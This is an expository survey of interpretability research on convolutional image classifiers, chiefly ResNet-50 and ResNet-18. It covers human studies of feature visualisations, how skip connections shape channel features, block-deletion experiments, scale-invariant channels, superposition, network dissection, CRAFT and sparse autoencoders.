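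Constant functions and linear functions of a single input are complete exceptions, since two points determine a straight line. Two points are not always enough to determine a linear function of two pixels. For example, x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both 0 at (0, 1) and both 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. Units whose activation can change only slowly are a partial exception. The proof of the second theorem does not apply if the viewer knows that the activation is everywhere less than twice as steep as a straight line between its two extremes.

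The theorem establishes that a misleading counterpart f′ exists for every unit, but not that training ever produces one. It also counts a prediction as a failure if it is badly wrong for a single possible image, and most possible images are noise that no one will ever show the network. However, the counterexamples are very simple functions, of a kind that training could easily produce. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often it does, because that depends on what kinds of function training tends to find. Their proofs also extend to photographs that strongly activate a unit, so the proofs give no reason to prefer these photographs to generated images.

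The theorem does establish that a generated image alone cannot show whether it is a reliable guide to a unit's behaviour. If people can use such images to predict that behaviour, it is because trained units happen to behave as people expect, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such experiment on channels inside a network. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a GoogLeNet channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly. They had to choose the strongly activating one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. As references, they also saw nine images that maximise the channel's activation and nine that minimise it. These reference images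 were either generated or photographs from ImageNet.

In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 participants chose correctly 72% of the time with generated images and 91% with photographs. When they saw only one maximising image, accuracy fell to about 65% with generated images and 73% with photographs.

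Generated images therefore contain usable information about a channel, but photographs contained more in every version of the test. Borowski and colleagues also found that people familiar with neural networks did no better than others, so lack of expertise doesn't explain the result. Participants did only slightly better on channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

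A more serious objection is that the reference photographs had an unfair advantage because participants were also judging photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because the images are meant to explain how the network responds to natural inputs. This is a fair answer if the aim is prediction, but it leaves open how participants made their choices. If the reference photographs all show dogs on lawns and one of the two options is a dog on a lawn, a participant can choose it without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the grass.

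### Covering part of the photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that makes this strategy useless. As in the later tests of MACO and VITAL, participants chose which of two partly covered copies of one photograph activated the channel more. Each copy was covered by a 90×90-pixel square, placed to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and to leave it as high as possible in the other. Both copies show the same dog on the same lawn, so participants had to know which part matters to the channel.

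Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation separates causes from things that merely accompany them. If so, generated images should have a clear advantage in this experiment. It again used GoogLeNet and Olah and colleagues' images, with five conditions of 50 online participants each. Chance accuracy was again 50%.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Generated | 67% |
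| Photographs, a mixture, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |

Every kind of reference image helped a little, and none was significantly better than another. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. Simple rules that ignore the channel scored almost as well; for example, always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object scored 63%.

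The 60% accuracy without any reference images matters for interpreting all such results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as the accuracy of people who have it minus the accuracy of people who don't. By this measure, generated images added about 7 percentage points in the task with covered photographs, compared with roughly 30 in Borowski's first experiment, where people without references were near chance.

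The advantage of photographs over generated images also disappeared. Part of that advantage may have come from recognising the same kind of scene, which doesn't help when both options show the same scene. But the new task was harder for everyone, and a difference is hard to detect when scores are so close together. In some trials the two covered copies produced similar activations, and people did better when the activations were further apart. A fixed-size square may also fail to isolate the part of the image that the channel responds to.

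In the test by Görgün and colleagues, even Fourier images scored about 20 percentage points higher than the same family of images did here. This strengthens the suspicion that their questions were easy, so VITAL's lead of 8 points over Fourier images is better evidence than its score of 95.2%.

### ResNet-50 and eight other networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task again with two different photographs on nine networks, including ResNet-50. They tested whether larger networks, or networks trained on more images, have units that are easier to understand. More than 1,900 online participants gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit. The units in ResNet-50 came from convolutions, batch normalisation layers and the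 outputs of residual blocks.

With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% by chance. Generated images helped less for every network, and no network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine.

People did substantially better with images generated from a version of ResNet-50 whose training had made it resistant to adversarial examples than with images from the ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the explanation that meaningless patterns spoil generated images, since the optimiser can produce fewer of them with a resistant network. Even for this network, photographs were far more helpful than generated images.

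The 80% figure depends on using the most extreme photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for ResNet-50 and for a ResNet trained on 400 million captioned images, with less extreme photographs as the options. They first used photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which are still strong because only about one photograph in a hundred activates the unit more. The reference images stayed the same. Scores fell sharply with photographs as references, and almost to chance with generated images. They then tested the 95th and 85th percentiles using only photographs as references, and scores fell further.

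This is the closest the experiments come to the situation in the theorem. People saw a unit's extremes and had to predict its behaviour slightly below them, and for ResNet-50 the generated images barely helped. The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its maximum and something unrelated at lower activations. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly. This makes such a split less likely but does not rule it out, because responses to two different features can overlap in one smooth distribution.

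The poor result for generated images may be partly due to how the researchers made them. Olah and colleagues had tuned their procedure for GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues readjusted only its most important settings for each network. Better images of the same ResNet-50 units might have scored higher. But this cannot explain the fall in scores with photographs, which were not generated. That fall suggests that looking at a unit's strongest responses, by either method, gives a limited understanding of how it behaves when it responds less strongly.

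Geirhos and colleagues used the GoogLeNet part of these data to test a prediction of their theory. If simple functions are easier to predict from their extremes, people should do better on units that are closer to linear. They started from photographs that strongly activate a unit and changed them step by step to raise the activation further. A linear unit's gradient would point in the same direction at every step, so they measured the angle between successive gradients. Across 84 units, smaller angles over the first few steps went with better human scores (a rank correlation of −0.36). The relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps, and a second measure of linearity showed no relationship (0.02). They reasonably call the evidence preliminary.

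### Measures that need no participants

Experiments with people are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop an automatic substitute. They also tried two simple measures, how rarely a unit is active and how concentrated its activation is within an image, but neither predicted how well people understood the unit. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel returned to the problem in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024).

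*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes several measures of this kind. It converts the example images for a unit into representations of their meaning and compares those representations. "Clarity" measures how easy it is to see what the examples have in common, and "polysemanticity" measures whether they fall into several unrelated groups. User studies compare the measures with people's judgements.

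Researchers could use such measures on every channel of a ResNet-50 to find the ones whose pictures are worth looking at. But clarity is a property of the example images, so a channel whose top photographs all show dogs on lawns can score well whether it responds to the dogs or the lawns.

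## What do skip connections do to the features in a channel?

The pictures discussed so far show a channel at one layer. In a ResNet one can also follow a channel from block to block, because an identity skip connection adds each input channel to the output channel with the same number. For channel k, the block computes

yₖ = ReLU(xₖ + Fₖ(x))

so whatever channel k held stays there unless the correction changes it. In a network without skip connections, a channel's number is arbitrary. One could renumber the channels of a layer, rearrange the next layer's weights to match, and get exactly the same outputs. In a ResNet, renumbering the channels after one block would make the next addition combine the wrong pairs, so one would have to renumber the whole stage in the same way.

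A projection skip connection mixes all the input channels, so channel k before it doesn't correspond to channel k after it. Within a stage, the skip connection adds channel k of the block's input to channel k of the block's correction, but the channel can still change which feature it represents. For example, suppose the input xₖ is 3 wherever there is grass and 0 elsewhere. A correction of −3 for grass and +3 for stripes would turn the grass channel into a stripe channel in a single block. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained ResNets do this.

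### From one tandem bicycle to nine

In *Visualizing Residual Networks*, Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) followed channels of ResNet-50 through the blocks of a stage. For each block's output, they found the nine ImageNet validation photographs that activated the channel most. Their most striking example is channel 1660 in stage 4. After the first block, one of the nine photographs showed a tandem bicycle. After the second block six did, and after the third all nine did. Taken separately, the second block's correction to this channel responded most to bicycles with two seats, and the third block's correction responded most to spokes.

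Chu and colleagues selected this example from a stage with 2,048 channels because it was interesting, so it shows that a channel can become more specific from block to block, but not how often this happens. One would also expect to find such a channel here, because "tandem bicycle" is one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the channel's average after the third block goes straight into the linear layer that computes the logits. The top nine photographs are also a sensitive measure, because a modest addition to the activations of tandem photographs could push them to the top of the list while the channel's response to everything else barely changed.

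Chu and colleagues also show eight channels chosen at random, which are more informative about the typical case. In stage 1, one channel became more selective for complex patterns of lines, and another went from slightly curved dark lines to loops and tighter curves. A third had no recognisable theme after the first block but later responded to parallel lines, and the fourth hardly changed. In stage 4, a channel for men in suits went from seven matching photographs to nine. Another channel's photographs were mostly of satellite dishes and cranes, and a perfume bottle dropped out of the set. A third channel lost its horned animals. Chu and colleagues count all four stage 4 channels as refinement, although they say the fourth, which responds to mosaics, changed little. Most of the eight channels changed as expected, but the sample is small, and the people judging it by eye expected to see refinement.

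Chu and colleagues did not systematically compare channels across projections, because the channel numbers before and after a projection don't correspond. In a preliminary search, a channel at the end of one stage usually shared top photographs with more than one channel at the start of the next, and those channels then diverged.

### Deleting blocks

If each block only refines what its channels already hold, a trained network should still work well after losing a block. The best-known evidence on this comes from Veit and colleagues, who deleted blocks from a 110-layer network. The network has 54 blocks and sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. To delete a block, they removed its correction F and kept its skip connection. Only deleting a block that shrinks the grid had a noticeable effect, and that effect was modest. A 66-block ResNet trained on ImageNet gave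 similar results, though the blocks that shrink the grid mattered more.

The error rose as more blocks were removed, from about 6% for an intact network to around 20% with ten blocks removed, and performance fell severely with twenty removed. Swapping blocks of matching shape also raised the error gradually.

Veit and colleagues explain this by the number of routes through the network. Two blocks (ignoring the ReLU after each addition) compute

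x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x))

so data can pass through both corrections, either one or neither, which makes four paths. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths, and deleting a block removes half of them. Most of those it removes are long. By their formula, deleting ten of 54 blocks leaves 34% of the paths that pass through five corrections, but only about 0.04% of those that pass through 27. Almost all of the gradient during training came through paths of 5 to 17 corrections, which make up 0.45% of the total. They then trained a network from scratch with only 23 random blocks active at a time, so that it saw mainly short paths. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant. On this reading, a ResNet behaves like an ensemble, a group of shallower networks whose answers combine.

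But the paths are not separate networks. Suppose F₂(z) = ReLU(z − 1), and both x and F₁(x) equal 0.8. F₂ outputs 0 for either value alone but 0.6 for their sum, 1.6, so neither path produces this output by itself. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive a formula that supports the ensemble view by writing a ResNet as a sum of terms involving one block, then pairs of blocks, and so on. But they also note that the analogy with an ensemble is inexact, because the paths share weights.

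Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, measured how far the paths are from independent. They ran ResNet-18 on 10,000 photographs with its eight corrections switched on and off in all 256 combinations. The average of the 256 outputs gave the same top class as the full network for only 0.6% of the photographs, though this is a harsh test because many of the combinations are badly damaged networks. They also split the output into the effects of single corrections, the extra effects of pairs, and so on up to all eight. The total squared effect was largest for groups of five, and for groups of ten among the 16 blocks of ResNet-34. If the corrections worked independently, all of the effect would come from single corrections, so the result rules out independent contributions. The exact group sizes mean less than they seem to, because the same calculation would peak at five or six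 of eight and at eleven of 16 if every combination produced an unrelated random output. This happens because there are many groups of that size and their effects combine many outputs.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, propose another explanation for the effects of deleting blocks. The first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of each feature and later blocks improve it, so channel k stands for the same feature throughout the stage. Deleting a block then gives the next one slightly worse estimates of the same features. A new kind of representation begins only at a projection. This explains why deleting the blocks that shrink the grid does more damage. Counting paths doesn't explain the difference, since every deletion removes half the paths.

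If the estimates are right on average, the corrections in a stage should average zero. Greff and colleagues tested this in ResNet-50 with 5,000 photographs. In the first three stages, the mean difference between a channel's activation and its final value in the stage was close to zero, and the spread of the differences shrank from block to block. In stage 4, activations in the earlier blocks were on average lower than their final values.

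This is weaker support than it looks. The output of the stage's last block is the natural stand-in for a feature's final value. The spread around that output would shrink even if the corrections were unrelated to each other, because fewer corrections remain to be added after each block. Greff and colleagues also reprint a picture from Chu and colleagues, in which a channel's top photographs change from a mixture of light sources and shiny highlights to almost entirely highlights. This seems to be the channel that Chu and colleagues captioned "Not randomly chosen".

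Refinement can also mean progress towards the right answer. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) compared each correction with the direction that would most quickly reduce the training loss, a measure of classification error. In four kinds of ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, corrections pointed partly in that direction, especially in later blocks. Early blocks behaved differently in the two networks without projections, where the first correction was up to twice the size of its block's input and deleting it ruined the network's performance. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks build new representations and later ones refine them. But a block can reduce the loss by either sharpening or replacing a channel's feature, so this result doesn't establish that a channel keeps its meaning.

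The deletions don't show what happens to the features in a single channel either, because classification accuracy reflects the combined effect of all the channels. The number of blocks in a stage also matters, since a stage with 18 blocks leaves far more room for gradual refinement than the two-block stages of ResNet-18.

### The same network without skip connections

To study individual channels, Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, along with a copy without skip connections for comparison. At three depths, from the first max pooling to the end of stage 1, they show the 16 photograph patches that most activate channel 18 of the ResNet, an average of all patches that activate it, and images generated to excite it. The pictures stay similar across these depths, which they attribute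 to the skip connections.

The example from the plain network is channel 19, which is little help as a comparison because there is no reason for channel 19 at one depth to correspond to channel 19 at another. A fairer test would search each layer of the plain network for the channel that best matches one in the layer before. Chu and colleagues tried something like this with AlexNet, an older network without skip connections, and found that few channels in neighbouring layers shared more than one of their top nine photographs.

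Kobayashi and Shouno also report a measurement that complicates the picture of steady refinement. After the first max pooling, 13 of the ResNet's 64 channels were zero for every validation photograph, compared with two in the plain network. Adding random positive noise to these inactive channels raised the ResNet's loss by 1.27 but did not measurably change the plain network's. Adding noise to one randomly chosen inactive channel at a time raised the ResNet's loss by 0.024.

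Kobayashi and Shouno speculate that the ResNet keeps some channels free for features that later blocks add. This is consistent with how the two kinds of network compute. A plain network can ignore an always-empty channel, because the weights that read from it get no gradient during training and shrink towards zero. In a ResNet, the skip connections also carry the noise forward to later blocks, which may use the same channel for something else. If so, these channels have no feature at the start of the stage for later blocks to refine. Kobayashi and Shouno did not show what the 13 channels contain in later blocks.

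### Skip, mix and overwrite

Longon turned the question of what happens to a channel into a number. For each channel of a block in ResNet-18, one generated image maximises the input that arrives over the skip connection, and another maximises the correction, both at the centre of the grid. If O is the channel's output after the addition and the ReLU, the mix ratio is

M = O(image made for the input) / O(image made for the correction)

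Here are three invented channels. Each sum gives the input's activation first and then the correction's.

| | Image made for the input | Image made for the correction | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 6 + 0 = 6 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 | 3 |
| Mix | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 |
| Overwrite | 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0.1 |

In the first channel, the input's feature passes through and dominates the output. In the second, the output responds equally to both features, like a logical "or". In the third, the correction cancels the old feature and adds a new one. Longon caps M at 5 and also sets it to 5 for channels whose correction is negative, treating them as skips.

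A low M need not mean that the block has removed the old feature. If the input's image gives 1 + 0 = 1 and the correction's image gives 0 + 10 = 10, M is again 0.1, but the block has left the old feature untouched and added a larger one. Longon looked for signs of active cancellation and found mixed evidence. The clearest support came from block 3.1, the second block of stage 3 (the numbering within a stage starts at zero). On ImageNet photographs that activated the input, stronger inputs were more strongly associated with lower corrections in that block's overwrite channels than in its skip channels. Blocks 1.1 and 2.1 did not show this difference. The mechanism for skipping seems simpler, since channels with a high M had smaller weights in the block's last convolution and batch normalisation.

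Overwriting dominated in the three blocks with projections. This agrees with Greff and colleagues' proposal that a new representation starts there, though the "input" in these blocks is already a mixture of channels produced by the projection. Blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, which have identity skip connections, showed a wider spread of skipping, mixing and overwriting. Block 4.1 also has an identity skip connection, but all of its channels had M below 0.25, the lowest range.

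So an identity skip connection allows a block to refine a channel's existing feature, but doesn't ensure that it will. By this measure, the last block of ResNet-18 responds far more to the images made for its corrections than to those made for its inputs. This doesn't contradict the tandem bicycle example, which comes from a different network and uses photographs. Calculating M for that example could help show whether the later blocks refined the channel's earlier feature or overwhelmed it.

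### A claim about scale

In some of the mixed channels, the input and the correction seemed to respond to the same pattern at two sizes. For example, the images for several channels in block 3.1 showed slanted cylinders, smaller for the input and larger for the correction. Adding the two would give a channel that responds to cylinders of either size. Longon calls such a channel scale invariant. These channels would help a classifier because an object's size in a photograph depends on its distance from the camera.

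Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, counts a channel as scale invariant if it meets two conditions. First, M must lie between 2/3 and 3/2, so that the output responds about equally to both images. Second, enlarging the image made for the input must raise the correction's activation above its original level, or above zero if that level was negative. The enlargement stretches the central 112×112 pixels to 224×224.

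Suppose the image of small cylinders gives an output of 4 and the image of large ones gives 5. M is then 0.8, which meets the first condition. If the correction's activation rises from 0.5 to 2 when the small cylinders are enlarged, the channel meets the second condition too.

| Block | Channels that meet both conditions | Share of the block |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6 | 9.4% |
| 2.0 | 2 | about 1.5% |
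| 2.1 | 23 | about 18% |
| 3.1 | 46 | about 18% |

No channels in the other three blocks qualified. Longon suggests that the receptive fields in stage 4, which are nearly as wide as the image, may leave little room for a second size.

A channel that combines two unrelated features can still meet the conditions. The second condition accepts any rise in activation, however small, and a correction that generally prefers coarse patterns may respond more to almost any enlarged image. Counting how often the conditions are met when the input of one channel is paired with the correction of another would give a baseline for the 18%. Longon wrote in the 2024 paper that the conditions were "certainly insufficient" and would probably produce false positives. That version had a third condition, that shrinking the correction's image must raise the input's activation.

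The results also depend on which images the optimiser happens to produce. In block 2.0, at least four channels met all three conditions in 2024, but only two met the two conditions kept in 2025. Dropping a condition cannot reduce the count if everything else stays the same, so the difference probably came from the generated images. Longon warns that the counts may vary for this reason.

Generated images can be a poor guide to how a channel responds to photographs. In 2024, Longon repeated the test using each channel's nine most activating photographs instead. Nine channels in block 2.1 and nine in block 3.1 passed both versions. These channels are better candidates than the rest, but the check is partial because it uses only the photographs that activate each channel most.

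The evidence so far is about what the channels respond to. Longon also tested whether the network uses them to recognise objects of different sizes, by ablating all 23 of them in block 2.1 and, separately, all 46 in block 3.1. Each ablated channel was fixed at its average activation, so it no longer carried information about the photograph. Longon then measured accuracy on the ImageNet validation photographs at their normal size and after cropping and enlarging them by 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. For comparison, Longon repeated this with ten random sets of channels that had failed the test, each containing the same number of channels as the original set.

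The measure is the accuracy after ablating the scale-invariant channels divided by the accuracy after ablating a random set. In an invented example, these accuracies are 60% and 59% for normal photographs, a ratio of 1.02, and 40% and 41% for enlarged photographs, a ratio of 0.98. This drop in the ratio would mean that the scale-invariant channels matter more, relative to the random ones, when objects are large. Longon found such a drop at all five enlargements in both blocks, and it was small but consistent across the random sets.

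The scale-invariant channels might be more useful in general, so Longon controlled for this when choosing the random sets. For block 2.1, Longon kept only random sets whose ablation lowered accuracy on normal photographs more than ablating the scale-invariant channels did. Such sets were rare in block 3.1, so Longon also accepted sets whose ablation left accuracy up to 1% higher than ablating the scale-invariant channels did.

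This precaution creates another problem, because a set chosen for doing unusual damage to accuracy on normal photographs will tend to do less unusual damage under any other condition, even one unrelated to size. Accuracy on enlarged photographs would then look relatively good, and the ratio would drop for that reason alone. Selection could therefore explain some of the effect, and possibly much of it, since the effect is small. Including unscreened random sets, or testing a change unrelated to size, such as altered brightness, would help show how much.

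The ablation removes a whole channel, so even a secure result would not show that the channel helps by adding a small version of a feature to a large one. A more specific test would hold only the correction in these channels fixed and leave the input alone. If the explanation is right, the network should then have more trouble with enlarged objects than with small ones. Cropping a photograph removes its edges as well as enlarging its centre, so a good test would separate these two effects.

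Longon asks for tests on a wider range of photographs and for an analysis of the weights, since two detectors for the same pattern at different sizes should have correspondingly scaled connections. The study also examines only single channels, so it could miss scale-invariant features spread over several. It has no comparison network either, and Longon proposes training the same architecture with and without skip connections and comparing how well each handles changes of size. A network without skip connections could still combine two sizes of a feature if both were present in one layer, so finding scale-invariant channels in a ResNet doesn't show that the skip connections are necessary for them.

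## Should one visualise single channels or directions across channels?

Longon's scale-invariant channels respond to one pattern at two sizes. Other channels are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated features. Their visualisations are hard to interpret because the top-activating photographs may show a mixture of features, and an optimised image may show only the one that activates the channel most.

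A channel that responds to a mixture of photographs isn't always polysemantic. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) shows a GoogLeNet channel that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. These have a similar shape, so the channel may respond to one feature that English has no word for.

One can visualise a direction instead of a single channel. A direction is a weighted sum of channels, such as channel 12 minus half of channel 40. A single channel is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. One draws an image for a direction by maximising the weighted sum instead of one channel's activation, but it is difficult to find directions worth drawing.

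### More features than channels

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposes that polysemantic channels arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has channels by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels, A and B, and must represent beaks, keyboards and wheels. A beak adds (1, 0) to the two activations, a keyboard adds (0, 1), and a wheel produces (1, 1). The next layer can then recover all three features:

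| Photograph contains | A | B | Beak: ReLU(A − B) | Keyboard: ReLU(B − A) | Wheel: ReLU(A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A keyboard | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A beak and a keyboard | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Channel A is polysemantic because it responds to both beaks and wheels, so maximising A could produce a picture of either. Maximising A − B should produce a beak, because a wheel activates A and B equally, which makes the difference 0.

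In the last row, a photograph of a parrot on a keyboard gives the same activations as a wheel, so the next layer cannot distinguish them. This matters little if such photographs are rare. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass a list of known features through a layer with fewer channels than features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that these networks represented more features than the layer had channels when each feature was usually absent.

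It is less certain how far trained image classifiers use superposition. Elhage and colleagues point out that GoogLeNet has polysemantic channels, which become more common in later layers. But channels can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them to give each feature its own. For example, if two channels represent beaks with the direction (1, 1) and keyboards with (1, −1), both channels respond to both features, although each could have represented just one. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) lists further causes, including noise during training. In all these cases the right direction would separate the features, so there is reason to look at directions whether or not superposition is the cause.

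### Are single channels special?

Bau and colleagues tested how well single channels match concepts that people have names for. They assembled photographs with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects, parts of objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

For each channel, they found the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the collection. They then enlarged the channel's grid to the size of the photograph, marked the area above that level, and compared it with the labelled area of each concept:

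IoU = area in both / area in either

IoU stands for "intersection over union", with both areas totalled over the whole collection. If a channel's marked area and the labelled buses each cover 1,000 pixels and overlap on 400, the IoU is 400/1,600 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

That threshold is low, since two areas of 1,000 pixels each pass it if they share only 77. It is low partly because each channel marks so few pixels. A channel that marks 0.5% of the pixels cannot score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them, even if every pixel it marks is correct. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. They also showed people the top image regions for AlexNet channels that already had agreed descriptions. People accepted the automatic label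 for 71% of these channels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first.

In the last convolutional layer, ResNet-152 had detectors for more distinct concepts than VGG, GoogLeNet or AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) added DenseNet to the comparison, and ResNet still had the most. Its best detectors for buses and aeroplanes had an IoU above 0.25. However, VGG detected the most distinct concepts per channel, so part of ResNet's lead comes from having more channels.

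Bau and colleagues then tested whether channels match concepts better than arbitrary directions do. They replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those channels. The mixing was a rotation, which loses no information because the next layer can undo it. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation on two more AlexNets, and the number fell in both. When they retrained the later layers of one network on the rotated activations, it reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation.

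So the channels of these networks are better to visualise than random directions, even though both carry the same information. But random directions are a weak baseline, so the test doesn't show that channels are better than carefully chosen directions. The test also counts a channel that responds to both beaks and wheels as a detector if it matches one of them well enough.

All the rotated networks were AlexNets, so the result is indirect evidence about ResNets. Bau and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation to AlexNet greatly reduced the number of detectors, and suggest that batch normalisation makes the axes easier to rotate during training. ResNets use batch normalisation throughout, yet ResNet-152 had the most detectors. Rotating the channels of a ResNet would show whether its axes are special too.

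Top photographs can be misleading. For some concepts, such as heads, the top photographs for a rotated direction (a random mixture of channels) looked highly consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single channel.

One can also split a polysemantic channel. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse et al., 2025) takes a channel that matters to two classes and replaces it with a separate channel for each, without changing the network's output. The method relies on different earlier channels exciting the original channel for each class. Any third feature in the original channel ends up in both new ones.

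### Factorising the activations of image crops

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for the directions behind one class at a time. They collect the images that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong, and cut random crops from them. They run each crop through the network and average each channel over positions. This gives a table A with one row per crop and one column per channel, which they approximate as a product of two smaller tables:

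A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each column of W is a direction, and U gives how much of each direction a crop contains. For example, a crop with activations (2, 4, 1) could be 2 × (1, 2, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1). Because U and W have no negative entries, directions cannot cancel each other. This suits activations that come out of a ReLU, which are also never negative.

A person then names each direction by looking at the crops where it is strongest. For the class "chain saw" in a ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues interpreted the directions as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. If a direction is hard to name, they take the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorise their activations at an earlier layer.

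To rank the directions, they multiply the amounts in U by random numbers M between 0 and 1 and record the resulting logit Y. The importance of direction i is its total Sobol index, the average share of the logit's variance that remains when all the other multipliers are fixed:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all M except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the variances are in the ratio 9 to 1, so the indices are 0.9 and 0.1.

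Fel and colleagues checked this ranking on more than 100,000 images by removing directions from UWᵀ in order of importance. The logit fell faster than with a ranking based on gradients. The advantage also appeared with other factorisations, which produce different directions, so this result supports the ranking but not the directions.

They also showed people five crops, four from one direction and one from another, and asked them to find the odd one out. Experts in machine learning were right 70% of the time and other people 61%, against 20% by chance. People can therefore see something in common among crops from the same direction, which shows that the directions are plausible but not that they are faithful.

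In a stronger test, people predicted a classifier's decisions on new images. In a task with huskies and wolves, people who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 95.5% of the time by the last session, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations and 84.1% with the best saliency method overall. CRAFT's advantage over saliency maps was small in a task with leaves. In a task with two species of fox, people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than those who saw none.

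### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions across the whole dataset instead of one class. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a layer. From the list of activations x, usually at one position, it computes a longer list of features z and then tries to rebuild x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec z

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

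‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second favours explanations that use few features. A common variant, TopK, instead keeps only the K largest features.

The formulas in the table of beaks, keyboards and wheels are such an encoder, with three features for two channels. When the activations are (1, 1), "one wheel" and "a beak plus a keyboard" both reconstruct them perfectly. The penalty is λ for the wheel and 2λ for the pair, so the autoencoder is trained to use the wheel, which is correct for most photographs but not for the parrot on the keyboard.

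There is little work of this kind on ResNets. Bereska and colleagues used autoencoders to estimate how many features per channel several networks hold, including a ResNet-18. They found that training networks to resist adversarial examples increased the number of features when the task was easy for the network's size and reduced it when the task was hard. Since this training doesn't always reduce superposition, we can't assume that less superposition helps explain why images generated from a ResNet-50 trained this way were easier to use.

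*SALVE* (2025) applies an autoencoder to the averaged final activations of a ResNet-18 trained further on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It ranks features by their average activation for each class and uses these features to guide changes to the network's weights. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studies an aircraft classifier that uses ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Several features matched recognisable parts of aircraft, but some remained polysemantic, and the network's final grid was too coarse to locate features precisely.

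Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed figures for a ResNet in *Archetypal SAE*. They trained autoencoders on ResNet-50 and four other networks, and compared ordinary autoencoders with an "archetypal" version, in which every direction must be close to a weighted average of real activations. Some of their results are for DINOv2, a vision transformer.

| Test | Network | TopK autoencoder | Relaxed archetypal autoencoder |
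|---|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | DINOv2 | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Similarity between training runs | DINOv2 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Alignment with class weights | ResNet-50 | 0.23–0.33 | 0.58–0.62 |
| Accuracy in identifying objects in collages | ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 96.0% |

For the collages, Fel and colleagues combined four objects from a known set in each image and checked whether each object got its own feature, a valuable test because the right answer is known. The ordinary autoencoder's 81.5% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time in the largest set, which had 20 objects. The archetypal version did much better, but both had the advantage of having exactly as many features as there were objects, a number nobody knows for ordinary photographs.

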